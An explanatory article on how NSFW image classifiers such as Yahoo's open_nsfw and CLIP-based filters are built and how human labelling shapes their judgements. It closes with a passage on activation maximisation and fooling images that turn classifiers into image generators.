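# Offensive-image classifiers used as image generators, and the human judgements in their labels

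## How an image classifier learns to score offensive content

An image classifier is a computer model that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of categories. Websites use classifiers to find pictures that their visitors might object to, which are usually tagged NSFW, short for "not safe for work". The tag mostly means sexual images, though some people also apply it to violent or otherwise offensive ones. The classifier learns from examples, not from a rule someone gives it for what makes an image offensive. Each example has a label, which is the category that a person, or sometimes another model, has assigned to it.

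On 30 September 2016 Yahoo publicly released open_nsfw, a classifier for detecting pornography. Within weeks, Gabriel Goh had connected it to an image generator and searched for the pictures it would score highest. In *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw* (2016), Goh described the results as "clearly pornographic". KDnuggets' *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, October* (2016) ranked the experiment first among that month's posts on Reddit's machine-learning forum, and by 21 October Boing Boing had covered it for a general readership in *Using Machine Learning to synthesize images that look NSFW but aren't* (2016).

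open_nsfw only gives an image a score; it doesn't store or generate images. The look of Goh's pictures must therefore have come from the generator, the search, or what the filter had learned from its labels about which images count as offensive. To tell these apart, we first need to know how the filter computes the score.

### How Yahoo built open_nsfw

open_nsfw is a convolutional neural network: a stack of layers, each of which computes patterns from the output of the layer below. A layer consists of small grids of adjustable numbers, or weights, that slide across the image and respond strongly wherever the image matches them. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures, shapes and parts of objects. Training the network means adjusting the weights, a little at a time, until its outputs fit the labels.

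Two Yahoo employees, Jay Mahadeokar and Gerry Pesavento (2016), described how the model was built in the blog post that announced it. Their team compared six network designs and released a thin version of a 50-layer residual network. "Residual" refers to shortcuts that carry a layer's input around it and add it back to the output, which keeps the training signal from fading in a deep network. "Thin" means half the usual number of filters (the small grids) in each layer. Each filter takes input from all the filters in the layer below, so halving the number in every layer cuts a typical layer's weights to about a quarter. Wolfram's *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1*, a repackaged copy, has 5,944,514 parameters and takes 24 megabytes. Other designs might have been more accurate, but Yahoo's model took little computing power. Mahadeokar and Pesavento reported that it scored an image in under half a second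 on an ordinary processor.

Training had two stages. In pretraining, the network learned to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a standard research collection, into 1,000 classes of animals and objects. The team then replaced the last layer, which had one output per class, with a new layer that had two outputs. In the second stage, fine-tuning, they trained the network further on NSFW images as positive examples and acceptable images as negative ones. They resized each image to 256 by 256 pixels, then flipped it horizontally and cropped it at random to 224 by 224, so that the network would not depend on exact positions. They set the learning rate of the new layer to five times that of the others because it was untrained, while the other layers had already learned things worth keeping in pretraining.

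That new layer takes in 1,024 numbers and puts out two, so it holds only about 2,000 of the network's nearly six million weights. Fine-tuning adjusted other layers too, but those started from weights learned on ImageNet. Mahadeokar and Pesavento observed that networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on NSFW images, and concluded that a better pretrained model helps. One plausible reading is that most of the filter's skill is general vision, and that the NSFW labels mainly determined how it sorts images it could already tell apart. The comparison does not establish this, though, because a better network design may simply do better at both tasks.

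### From two units to a score

The last layer has one output unit for NSFW and one for acceptable images. Call their values $z_N$ and $z_S$. They can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_N}}{e^{z_N} + e^{z_S}}$$

Suppose a photograph gives $z_N = 2.0$ and $z_S = 0.5$ (invented values). Then $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and the score is $7.39 / 9.04 \approx 0.82$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{z_N}$ gives an equivalent form:

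$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_N - z_S)}}$$

The score depends only on the gap between the two units' values. A gap of zero gives 0.5. The sample image in Yahoo's instructions scores 0.1406, which means the acceptable unit's value was about 1.8 higher than the other's.

Suppose the same photograph had a wide landscape behind the figure. If the landscape raises $z_S$ to 2.5 while $z_N$ stays at 2.0, the score falls from 0.82 to 0.38, although the NSFW unit responds as strongly as before. A low score can therefore mean that the network detected little sign of pornography, or that it detected a lot of whatever the acceptable training images had in common. Goh later ran an experiment that activated the two units separately and together.

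The labels affect training through the loss, a number that measures how badly the score fits the label and that training reduces. For a softmax classifier, the standard loss is $-\ln s$ if the label is NSFW and $-\ln(1-s)$ if the label is acceptable. With a score of 0.82, the photograph above has a loss of 0.20 if it is labelled NSFW and 1.70 if it is labelled acceptable. Training widens the gap $z_N - z_S$ slightly under the NSFW label and narrows it under the acceptable label, with a push about four and a half times as strong. The labels are the only information in fine-tuning about what "offensive" means, so if labellers tend to mark a certain kind of picture as NSFW, the network will learn to score that kind of picture highly, whether or not those labels are justified.

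### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Before a filter can use scores to block images, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter treats an image as offensive. An acceptable image above the threshold is a false positive, and an offensive image below it is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable images that the filter flags, and the false negative rate is the share of offensive images that it misses.

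In a hypothetical set of ten images, the four labelled NSFW score 0.97, 0.88, 0.61 and 0.35, and the six labelled acceptable score 0.72, 0.41, 0.15, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02.

| Threshold | Offensive images missed | Acceptable images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.2 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |

No threshold gets all ten right, because one acceptable image scores higher than two of the offensive ones. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. A ROC curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the share of offensive images caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. In the notes that accompany *open_nsfw*, Yahoo advises developers to draw this curve using their own images and their own definition of what is safe, and to pick a threshold from it. As a rough guide, Yahoo called scores below 0.2 probably safe and scores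 above 0.8 very probably NSFW. It left the scores in between to the developer, with human moderators for the edge cases.

False positive rates that sound low can still produce a great many false positives. LAION, a non-profit that publishes very large collections of web images with their captions, built a detector by the same route as Yahoo, fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, tested it on 1,000 images from each of five categories, whose labels they had checked by hand. It caught 96.45% of the NSFW images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. Now apply those rates to a million images of which 4% are pornographic, the low end of a range that BigDATAwire (2016) quoted for the internet as a whole. The filter would catch 38,580 of the 40,000 pornographic images and miss 1,420. It would also flag 76,416 acceptable ones,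 so two out of every three flagged images would be mistakes. (The rates may well differ on another collection, which is why Yahoo told developers to test on their own.)

All of these rates are calculated as if the labels were correct. If the training and test labels share a bias, any decision in which the filter reproduces that bias counts as correct.

### What Yahoo disclosed and what it withheld

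Yahoo published the trained network, including its weights, but not the training images. It wrote in its notes that the images were "editorially labelled" and that it could not release the dataset "or other details due to the nature of the data". Yahoo said little else about the labelling, and did not explain who the editors were, how many of them looked at each image, what instructions they had or what happened when they disagreed. The Register's *Yahoo! couldn't! detect! hackers! in! its! network! but! can! spot! NSFW! smut!* (2016) remarked that, without the dataset, readers would have to collect explicit pictures themselves.

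Yahoo's secrecy about the pornography is understandable, since it may have had no right to redistribute some of the images. Its reason for withholding the acceptable images, or even a description of them, is less clear. The acceptable unit learned from those images, and the landscape example shows that they affect the score as much as the pornography does.

Yahoo disclosed more about the model's limits. The model covers only pornographic images, not drawings, cartoons, text or graphic violence. Yahoo called the definition of NSFW "subjective and contextual", noted that an image objectionable in one setting can be suitable in another, and did not guarantee accuracy. It published a graph of error rates for the designs it had compared, but warned that the figures were specific to its own test images. The model's design fits poorly with a contextual definition, because the network receives only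 pixels and gives a photograph the same score in a medical textbook as on a pornographic site. There is a separate dispute over how people settle a subjective definition when they have to label thousands of images.

### Two later designs built on CLIP

Many later filters do not start from ImageNet. They start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and that places images and texts in one space, so that their similarity can be measured. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. (Goh, by then at OpenAI, is one of the co-authors.) CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for texts, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, an embedding. The similarity of an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $v$ is the cosine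 of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

In each training step, CLIP receives a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs. Training makes each image's embedding more similar to that of its own text and less similar to those of the other texts in the batch. Afterwards, CLIP can classify images without further training. The user writes a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the category whose description has the embedding closest to the image's. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original 50-layer residual network without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

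CLIP can be turned into an NSFW filter by putting a small classifier on top of it. LAION's version passes the 768 numbers of an image's CLIP embedding through four layers to a single output. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw* lists the layer sizes, which add up to about 214,000 weights, compared with nearly six million in Yahoo's open_nsfw. The final step turns the output into a score, using the same function that Yahoo's filter applies to the gap between its two outputs. Because CLIP already extracts most of the visual features needed, such a classifier can be trained on very few labels. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of image safety filters, describes one trained on 800 labelled images to detect five kinds of unsafe content. With so few examples, each individual judgement has more influence on the classifier.

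The other design uses no labelled images. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, came with a filter that, as Qu and colleagues explain, compares the CLIP embedding of each finished picture with the embeddings of 20 sensitive concepts, among them "nude" and "sex". The filter blocks a picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's public description, natolambert wrote that the developers had deliberately hidden the list of concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, and had set the weight for each concept by hand. Human judgement still enters through the choice of words, the hand-set numbers, and the 400 million pieces of web text from which CLIP learned which pictures go with the word "nude".

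### Where the filters run

Social platforms and search engines were the first large users. BigDATAwire noted in 2016 that their operators had already spent large sums on private systems of this kind. Mahadeokar and Pesavento suggested that a search engine could also use the score in its ranking, moving high-scoring images down the results instead of blocking them. Yahoo has since archived open_nsfw, but the network remains in circulation. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted 1,050 copies of the repository in March 2025, and *Open-NSFW 2* is a version for newer software.

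Developers also use the same kind of filter to select training data for image generators. LAION attached NSFW scores to its collections so that users could leave out unwanted images, and NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, part of a toolkit for preparing training data, applies LAION's small CLIP classifier with a default threshold of 0.5. Stability AI says in *Stable Safety* that it removes unsafe images from the training data of the Stable Diffusion versions it develops alone. Some dataset builders now run several filters at once. *MONET* (2026), a collection of captioned images, excludes any image flagged by at least one of three classifiers. This step removed 1.19 million images, about 1% of the pool. The builders accepted some false positives to reduce false negatives, since a rule like this has a false positive rate at least as high as that of its worst classifier.

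The last place these classifiers are used is on the output of image generators. Stable Diffusion's filter, for example, checks each picture after the model has made it and before the user sees it. A user whose harmless picture is blocked, or someone whose photograph is taken down by a platform, at least knows that something happened, but hardly anyone will notice that a photograph is missing from a training set of 118.6 million.

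## Who decides which images count as offensive

Yahoo's editors presumably judged each training image individually. Many later classifiers got their labels with less effort, from the forum that hosted an image, a half-trained model, or ratings that psychologists had collected for another purpose. The people whose judgements went into those labels often did not know they were defining "offensive" for a filter.

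### Labels taken from an image's source

The quickest way to label an image is to record where it came from. *NSFW Data Scraper* (alex000kim, 2019) is a set of scripts for downloading tens of thousands of images and sorting them into five categories: porn, hentai (which here includes other pornographic drawings), sexy, neutral and drawings. Most of the images come from subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. The scripts use a separate list of web addresses for each category and label each image according to the list it came from.

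Reddit's users and moderators decided which pictures belonged in a forum, and alex000kim decided which category each forum represented, so nobody had to judge whether a particular image was pornographic. The developer calls the categories "loosely defined". "Sexy" means sexually explicit but not pornographic, with nude photos, Playboy and bikinis as the examples, so a nude and a beach photograph can carry the same label. The same beach photograph could also be labelled "neutral" if someone had posted it in a travel forum.

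A classifier that alex000kim trained on these images reached 91% accuracy and often confused "porn" with "sexy". The scripts pick the test images at random from the same download, so the 91% mostly measures how well the classifier predicts which list an image came from, which overlaps a good deal with recognising pornography but is not the same skill.

Checking images by hand turns up labelling errors in both directions. *VModA* (2025), a paper on an image moderation system, shows examples from a pornography dataset. Some images labelled "neutral" used ordinary objects to represent sexual organs, while some labelled "porn" contained nothing explicit when viewed on their own. Labelling images by their source would easily produce the second kind of error, since a picture can have a sexual meaning on a forum that it lacks elsewhere.

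### Using a classifier to correct its own labels

Gant Laborde, a developer at the company Infinite Red, trained a classifier on images from the scraper and described the work in a tutorial on freeCodeCamp. Like Yahoo's, it was a fine-tuned ImageNet network, and it reached 91% accuracy on the test images. The training set had 300,000 images, too many to check by hand, so Laborde used the classifier to look for mistakes. Wherever its answer differed from the label, the label might be wrong. This left about 5,400 images to look at. (An error rate of 9% over 300,000 images would give 27,000, or 5,400 for each of the five categories, so the figure may be per category.)

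This is a sensible way to find isolated mistakes. If a training set contains 1,000 ordinary beach photographs of women and 20 are labelled "porn" by accident, the network learns from the other 980, gives the 20 a low porn score, and so flags them for review. But if 900 of the 1,000 are labelled "sexy", the network learns to give such photographs a high sexy score. That score matches the 900 labels, so nobody reviews them. The reviewer sees only the 100 photographs labelled "neutral", which now look like the errors.

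Laborde recognised part of this problem, writing that the method did "nothing for bias on the false positives", but argued that a filter for NSFW images probably needs to catch offensive ones more than it needs to avoid false alarms. That may be right for some websites, but setting this priority also means choosing in advance who will be harmed by the filter's errors.

Soon after Laborde put the classifier on a public website, users reported that it was "overly sensitive to females" and kept misclassifying the actor Jeff Goldblum. The test score had revealed neither problem, and Laborde noted that test data usually comes from the same source as training data. Several weeks of retraining with new images raised accuracy to 93%. Laborde called the new model far more accurate in practice, but gave no separate error rates for pictures of women and men.

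### Moral ratings from 2,716 people

Some filters for offensive images cover more than sexual content. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduces Q16, a classifier meant to help people document large image collections. It is named after a question in a standard questionnaire about datasets, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety if viewed directly.

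Q16 is built on CLIP. Qu and colleagues explain that training begins with a pair of sentences such as "This image is positive" and "This image is negative". CLIP turns each sentence into an embedding. Training then adjusts the two embeddings to fit a set of labelled images, without changing CLIP. The classifier gives a new image the label of whichever embedding is closer to the image's own. Schramowski and colleagues got above 90% accuracy with only 60 training images, and 96.3% with about 1,500.

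The labels come from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), which Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) assembled for research in moral psychology. They paid 476 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to search for pictures that represented moral concepts. About 90% of the workers were in the United States and the rest in India. The roughly fifty concepts included "Cruelty", "Theft" and "Hedonism", but none named sex or nudity. The researchers then added some pictures of their own and screened the whole pool, which left 2,941 images.

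A different set of 2,716 people rated the images. Of these, 1,812 were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, 49% of them men, with an average age of 37. The other 904 were psychology undergraduates at the University of Melbourne, 24% of them men, with an average age of 19. Crone and colleagues made sure that at least five American liberals, five conservatives and five moderates or others rated each image on each scale. The morality scale ran from 1, for an image that portrayed something "immoral/blameworthy", to 5, for "moral/praiseworthy".

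To turn these ratings into labels, Schramowski and colleagues counted an image as inappropriate if its average rating was below 2.5 and as a counterexample if it was above 3.5. That gave them 962 inappropriate images and 712 counterexamples, and they left out the 1,267 in between. The 96.3% accuracy therefore applies only to images whose average rating was fairly clear.

An average can also hide a lot of disagreement. If five people rate an image 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4, the average is 2.4 and the label is "inappropriate", although two of the five found the content praiseworthy. Crone and colleagues found that between 40% and 60% of the variation in individual morality ratings came from the images themselves, which they described as "fair" agreement. The rest came from the raters and from noise. Each image had about 35 ratings per scale on average, so the averages were much more reliable than any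 single rating. But the raters were American online workers and Australian students, and people elsewhere might produce different averages that are equally reliable.

The raters also answered a different question from the one Q16 is supposed to answer. They judged whether an image portrayed something immoral, and a photograph of a cruel act can do so without being offensive. When Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 on ImageNet's 1,000-class collection, using a stricter cutoff of 1.5 for the negative examples, it flagged 40,501 of about 1.33 million images. The classes with the most flagged images were gas masks (797), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725). It also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders. The researchers acknowledged that such objects might not be inappropriate in a collection for training a general object classifier.

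Q16's developers warned that it "may primarily mirror the moral compass" of SMID's raters, and advised people to inspect the images it flagged rather than delete them automatically. Researchers have since used Q16 more automatically. According to Qu and colleagues, they often combine it with a detector of sexual images to identify unsafe content in general. That detector was trained on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images, so the combined system relies on both those labels and the moral ratings of SMID's 2,716 raters.

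### Judging categories instead of images

ImageNet's full collection has 14 million images in 21,841 categories, with names taken from WordNet, a database of English words. Its creators searched the web for each name and paid workers to confirm that the results matched. If the name was a slur, the workers were in effect confirming that certain people looked like the slur. The creators had removed names marked as offensive in WordNet, but many other offensive names remained.

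In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), a team that included some of ImageNet's creators, reviewed the dataset's 2,832 categories of people. The reviewers were 12 graduate students from four countries. They flagged a category as unsafe if its name was "offensive", such as a slur, or "sensitive", such as a term for a religion or sexual orientation that could offend if applied inappropriately. They did not rate severity, and any potential for offence was enough. They flagged 1,593 categories, and the team planned to remove them all, along with 600,040 images.

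These judgements were about the categories' names. "Orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" were among the sensitive categories, though a photograph of either may be innocuous. A category with a harmless name can also contain offensive pictures. Yang and colleagues asked online workers how easily each of the remaining 1,239 names called up a mental image, and recommended keeping only the 158 that scored at least 4 out of 5, but they did not check the pictures themselves for offensive content.

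The review also had little relevance to the part of ImageNet that matters most for NSFW filters, the 1,000-class subset on which developers usually pretrain them. That subset has only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. However, people also appear in many of the other classes. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) report in *Large Datasets* that face-detection software found at least 101,070 people in 83,436 images.

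To find offensive pictures among them, Prabhu and Birhane scored the images with Laborde's classifier. They added up its scores for porn, hentai and sexy, and averaged the total over each of the 1,000 classes. They then compared these averages with the average gender that a face-analysis model had estimated for each class, where 0 means female and 1 means male. Five classes stood out:

| ImageNet class | Mean NSFW score | Mean estimated gender | Mean estimated age |
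|---|---|---|---|
| Bikini | 0.859 | 0.18 | 24.9 |
| Maillot (one-piece swimsuit) | 0.802 | 0.18 | 25.9 |
| Maillot, tank suit | 0.769 | 0.18 | 26.7 |
| Miniskirt | 0.620 | 0.19 | 30.0 |
| Brassiere | 0.610 | 0.16 | 25.0 |

The scores in this table come from a classifier whose training data gave bikinis as an example of "sexy", so the high score for the bikini class mostly reproduces that definition. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of gender from that of clothing. ImageNet has a class for swimming trunks, and its absence from the table may point to an effect of gender, but the method that grouped the five classes used estimated gender as well as the NSFW score. The gender estimates are unreliable too, since the two face-analysis models that Prabhu and Birhane tried agreed only moderately on how far each class leaned towards men or women (a correlation of 0.72). Prabhu and Birhane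 regard guessing gender from appearance as scientifically flawed.

Prabhu and Birhane used the classifier's scores only to make a shortlist. Five volunteers, three men and two women, went through about 7,000 images from high-scoring classes, and all five agreed on 61 that were pornographic, exposed someone's private parts or were voyeuristic. In the bikini class, where the average NSFW score was 0.859, they confirmed 24 voyeuristic beach photographs. The volunteers' criteria differed from the classifier's. Prabhu and Birhane objected mainly to the lack of consent, and a secretly taken photograph may look just like a posed one.

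The shortlist also limited what the volunteers could find, because a search that starts from an NSFW score is unlikely to find violence against someone who is fully dressed. Schramowski and colleagues later reported that Q16 had flagged several misogynistic images the survey had missed, including one of an injured woman in an abaya.

Prabhu and Birhane found that an image collection from the Chinese company Tencent still included at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's team had rejected. They also found slurs among the category names in another collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Its curators withdrew it after the press covered the researchers' work.

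### How much people disagree

Who labels the images matters more when people disagree about which ones are offensive. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, tested for such disagreement with a dataset called DIVE. They recruited 637 people and divided them into 30 groups of similar size, one for every combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. The raters judged 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The set included 300 images considered possibly sexually explicit, 250 possibly violent and 450 possibly biased. Raters from 20 to 30 of the groups scored each image from 0 ("not at all harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful").

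Overall agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is low, but Rastogi and colleagues had deliberately favoured images that earlier raters had disagreed about. A random sample of web images would contain many more easy cases.

Ratings differed modestly between groups. Women rated the images as more harmful to themselves than men did, averaging 1.08 against 0.85. Rastogi and colleagues estimated a 0.55 probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, at 0.57. Age made almost no difference (0.503 for the youngest against the oldest). Group membership was also a weak predictor of a person's view of a particular image. Women agreed with one another only 4% more than with men. Young Black raters were the most cohesive group,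 agreeing with one another nearly 40% more than with outsiders.

These gaps could still change some labels. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five, a size safety evaluations often use, and counted the images that a panel from one group would flag but a panel of everyone else would not. Panels of women flagged 9 to 14 additional images for each type of harm. For the explicit images, that is at most 14 of the 300, or under 5%. Panels disagreed more about stereotypes. Those made up of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images for possible bias that the other raters passed.

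Sexual content seems to divide people less than some other kinds of offence. When Rastogi and colleagues compared two automatic filters with raters trained in safety policy, all three called the same 88 images unsafe, and 51 were from the explicit set. However, the study probably missed some of the range of opinion. All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and had signed up for studies with harmful content, so people who find such images most upsetting may have stayed away.

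Raters' comments show that they can agree on a label for different reasons. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 of these comments. For a generated picture of a secretary sitting on a table, raters cited sexual content as a reason for harm in 19 ratings and stereotyping in 18, and marked the picture as not harmful in 4. Some wrote that the picture made a secretary look sexually available, while others objected to the assumption that a secretary must be a woman. A training set with a single NSFW label would combine the two complaints and teach a classifier to associate both with the same pixels.

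The wording of the question also matters. The gaps in DIVE shrank when raters were asked how harmful other people would find an image. The probability fell from 0.55 to 0.52 for women and men, and from 0.57 to 0.53 for Black and White raters. *Mind the Gesture* (2025), a study of offensive hand gestures, told raters to set their own opinion aside and judge a gesture by the norms of a particular country. It also asked them whether the gesture might offend grandparents, women or minorities, or had ever caused religious offence. Such questions make it easy for a gesture to count as offensive, and the same raters would probably flag many fewer gestures if asked only whether most people today would object.

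Few studies allow a comparison between countries. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, screened 1,062 candidate papers and found only eight datasets that included both the raters' demographics and their countries. They grouped countries into cultural zones using a worldwide survey of values. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict safety ratings even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. About 10% of items were culturally sensitive, meaning that raters chosen without regard to culture would probably call them safe but people from some cultural zone would not.

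Most of this evidence concerns text, though. Only two of the eight datasets, including DIVE, consist of generated images. Cultural zone on its own accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters, and demographics for about the same. Most differences between raters are individual, so recruiting a set number of people from each group will not capture them.

### Three ways for labels to become skewed

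If a filter flags women more often than men in comparable pictures, as Laborde's users reported, there are at least three possible causes, which can occur together.

A label is prejudiced if a labeller marks a photograph of a woman as NSFW but passes a matching photograph of a man under the same instructions. Finding such labels would require matched pictures. DIVE measured gaps between women and men as raters, not between pictures of women and pictures of men, so it cannot show whether this happens. Hiring more women as labellers would probably raise the number of flagged images somewhat, but it might not change the proportions of women and men in them.

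A labelling rule can itself treat men's and women's bodies differently. *SafeVision* (2025), a paper on an image filter that follows written policies, contains a long definition of a category called "Sexy". Several items explicitly apply the same standard to everyone. Close-ups of the groin or buttocks count for men and women alike, and same-sex and opposite-sex couples are treated equally. But one item, on images of people covering their genitals, nipples or anus, applies only to women. An impartial labeller who followed this definition would still produce labels that differed by gender. Measuring the labellers' accuracy can't show whether that difference is justified, because it comes from the rule.

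The remaining cause of skew is an unrepresentative choice of images, which can occur even when every label is correct under an even-handed rule. Using one of their face-analysis models, Prabhu and Birhane counted 26,840 women and 73,746 men in ImageNet's 1,000-class subset. Women therefore made up about 27% of the people, but they were the large majority in the five classes in the table above. Search engines add to the skew by favouring typical pictures. Yang and colleagues noted that ImageNet's images of mothers mostly show women holding children, although a woman pictured without children can also be a mother.

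### A worked example of fair labels and a skewed score

An invented training set of 1,000 images shows how large an effect the choice of images can have. Half the images are NSFW, every label is correct, and each image contains one person. Women appear in 90% of the NSFW images and 40% of the acceptable ones, and men appear in the rest. The set therefore has 450 NSFW and 200 acceptable images of women, and 50 NSFW and 300 acceptable images of men.

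If a classifier could detect only the person's gender, its best estimate of the probability that an image is NSFW would be $450/650 \approx 69\%$ for a woman and $50/350 \approx 14\%$ for a man. Training pushes the scores towards these values because the loss is smallest when each score equals the share of NSFW images among those the classifier can't tell apart.

Now add a second cue. Bare shoulders are three times as common in NSFW images as in acceptable ones, and this ratio is the same for women and men. The easiest way to combine the cues is with odds, the probability that an image is NSFW divided by the probability that it is acceptable. An independent cue multiplies the odds by its own ratio:

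$$\text{woman: } \frac{0.9}{0.4} \times 3 = 6.75 \qquad\qquad \text{man: } \frac{0.1}{0.6} \times 3 = 0.5$$

These odds correspond to probabilities of $6.75/7.75 \approx 87\%$ for a woman with bare shoulders and $0.5/1.5 \approx 33\%$ for a man. In a two-output classifier like Yahoo's, the logarithm of the odds is the difference $z_N - z_S$ between the units, which would be about 1.9 for the woman and −0.7 for the man. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter flags only the woman.

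No label mentions gender, but the classifier can still learn to use it, because hair, clothing and body shape are visible in the pixels and training rewards the use of anything that helps predict the label. The 87% figure is correct for the training set, where 87% of the pictures of women with bare shoulders are NSFW, but it is wrong for a collection with a different mix, such as holiday photographs.

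The error rates can differ greatly between images of women and men. Suppose bare shoulders appear in 60% of the NSFW images and 20% of the acceptable ones. At the same threshold, the filter wrongly flags 20% of the acceptable images of women and none of the acceptable images of men. It also misses every NSFW image of a man, because no image of a man scores above 33%. A real network uses far more than two cues, and clear nudity would usually outweigh gender, so the actual differences should be smaller.

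If women had appeared equally often in both halves of the set, gender would not have helped predict the label. Anyone with bare shoulders would then have scored 75%, and the filter would have flagged the man as well as the woman. Having more careful people relabel the original 1,000 images would change nothing, because all the labels were already right.

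## How a classifier can be made to generate images

Yahoo's filter takes in 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and returns one score. If each colour value has 256 possible levels, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. The score, rounded to four decimal places, can take only 10,001 values. An enormous number of images must therefore share the same score, so nobody can work backwards from 0.98 to the one image that produced it. One can search for an image that scores highly, but the result depends heavily on the search method.

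### Activation maximisation

The basic search is called activation maximisation. It changes an image step by step so that a chosen unit of the network responds more strongly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the simplest version:

1. Start with an image of random noise, $x_0$.
2. Run the image through the classifier and record the unit's response, $a(x)$.
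3. Work out, for every colour value of every pixel, how much the response would rise if that value went up slightly. These numbers together form the gradient.
4. Add a small multiple $\epsilon$ of the gradient to the image.
5. Repeat until the response is high enough or a set number of steps has passed.

As a formula, each step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

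A single backward pass through the layers computes all 150,528 numbers in step 3. Training a network uses the same calculation to adjust the weights to suit the images. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

The searcher also has to choose what to maximise. In an ImageNet classifier, raising the raw value of the "hartebeest" unit tends to raise the "impala" unit too, because the two antelopes look alike. In a filter with two outputs, raising $z_N$ alone can likewise leave $z_S$ high, and then the score stays low. Maximising the logarithm of the score avoids this, since its gradient contains both units:

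$$\nabla \ln s = (1 - s)\,(\nabla z_N - \nabla z_S)$$

However, the factor $(1-s)$ shrinks the gradient as the classifier's score rises. It halves the gradient at a score of 0.5 and divides it by 1,000 at 0.999, so the search nearly stops once the score is close to 1.

### Why the result looks like noise

Activation maximisation run this way quickly finds images with very high scores, which usually look like static. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) followed the gradient on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, until the network gave each image a score of 99.99% for the target class. Most of the images were unrecognisable.

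They got similar results without gradients, by mutating images at random and keeping whichever scored highest. When each pixel could mutate independently, the median score after 20,000 rounds was only 21.59%, though 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. When the mutations changed a formula that draws regular patterns, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Those patterns often contained a feature of the class. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background but no ball, and the "starfish" image combined the orange of the animal with the blue of water. Many images repeated the same feature, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the score a little.

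Some arithmetic shows why static can score so well. Suppose that raising any one of the 150,528 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes the gap $z_N - z_S$ at a rate of 0.001, upwards for some values and downwards for others (an invented figure). Now shift every value by 0.02, about five of the 256 levels, always in the direction that widens the gap. The shifts add up to $150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times 0.02 \approx 3.0$, enough to take a score from 0.50 to 0.95. If the directions were random, most of the shifts would cancel and the gap would typically move by less than 0.01. Ordinary static therefore has almost no effect on the score, but static that follows the gradient has a large one, and a person can't tell the two apart. (Real networks are not this linear, so the search has to recompute the gradient at every step.)

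Training does little to prevent this. A classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, $p(y|x)$, and it can do that by drawing boundaries between the kinds of image in its training set. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the area its training images occupy. Static deep inside that region gets a confident score even though nothing like it appeared in training. Yahoo's filter has only two outputs, "NSFW" and "acceptable", so it divides all images between them, including those that are not photographs of anything.

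Adding such a category helps only sometimes. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained an ImageNet classifier with 9,000 fooling images as an extra class, the median score of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. With a classifier of handwritten digits, they could still evolve unrecognisable images that scored 99.99% after 15 rounds of this retraining.

Newer architectures, such as the vision transformers behind many current image models, have the same weakness. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) generated random-looking images that two vision transformers scored at 0.9 or more for a chosen digit. They also compared simpler networks of one, two and six layers. The images for the one-layer network looked somewhat like digits, but those for the deeper networks looked completely random. The images were judged by eye, and the experiments covered only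 handwritten digits, but the results give no reason to expect that a larger classifier will produce more natural images by itself.

### Priors written by hand

What the search lacks is a measure of how likely $x$ is to be an image at all, $p(x)$. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the joint probability of the image and the label:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y|x)$$

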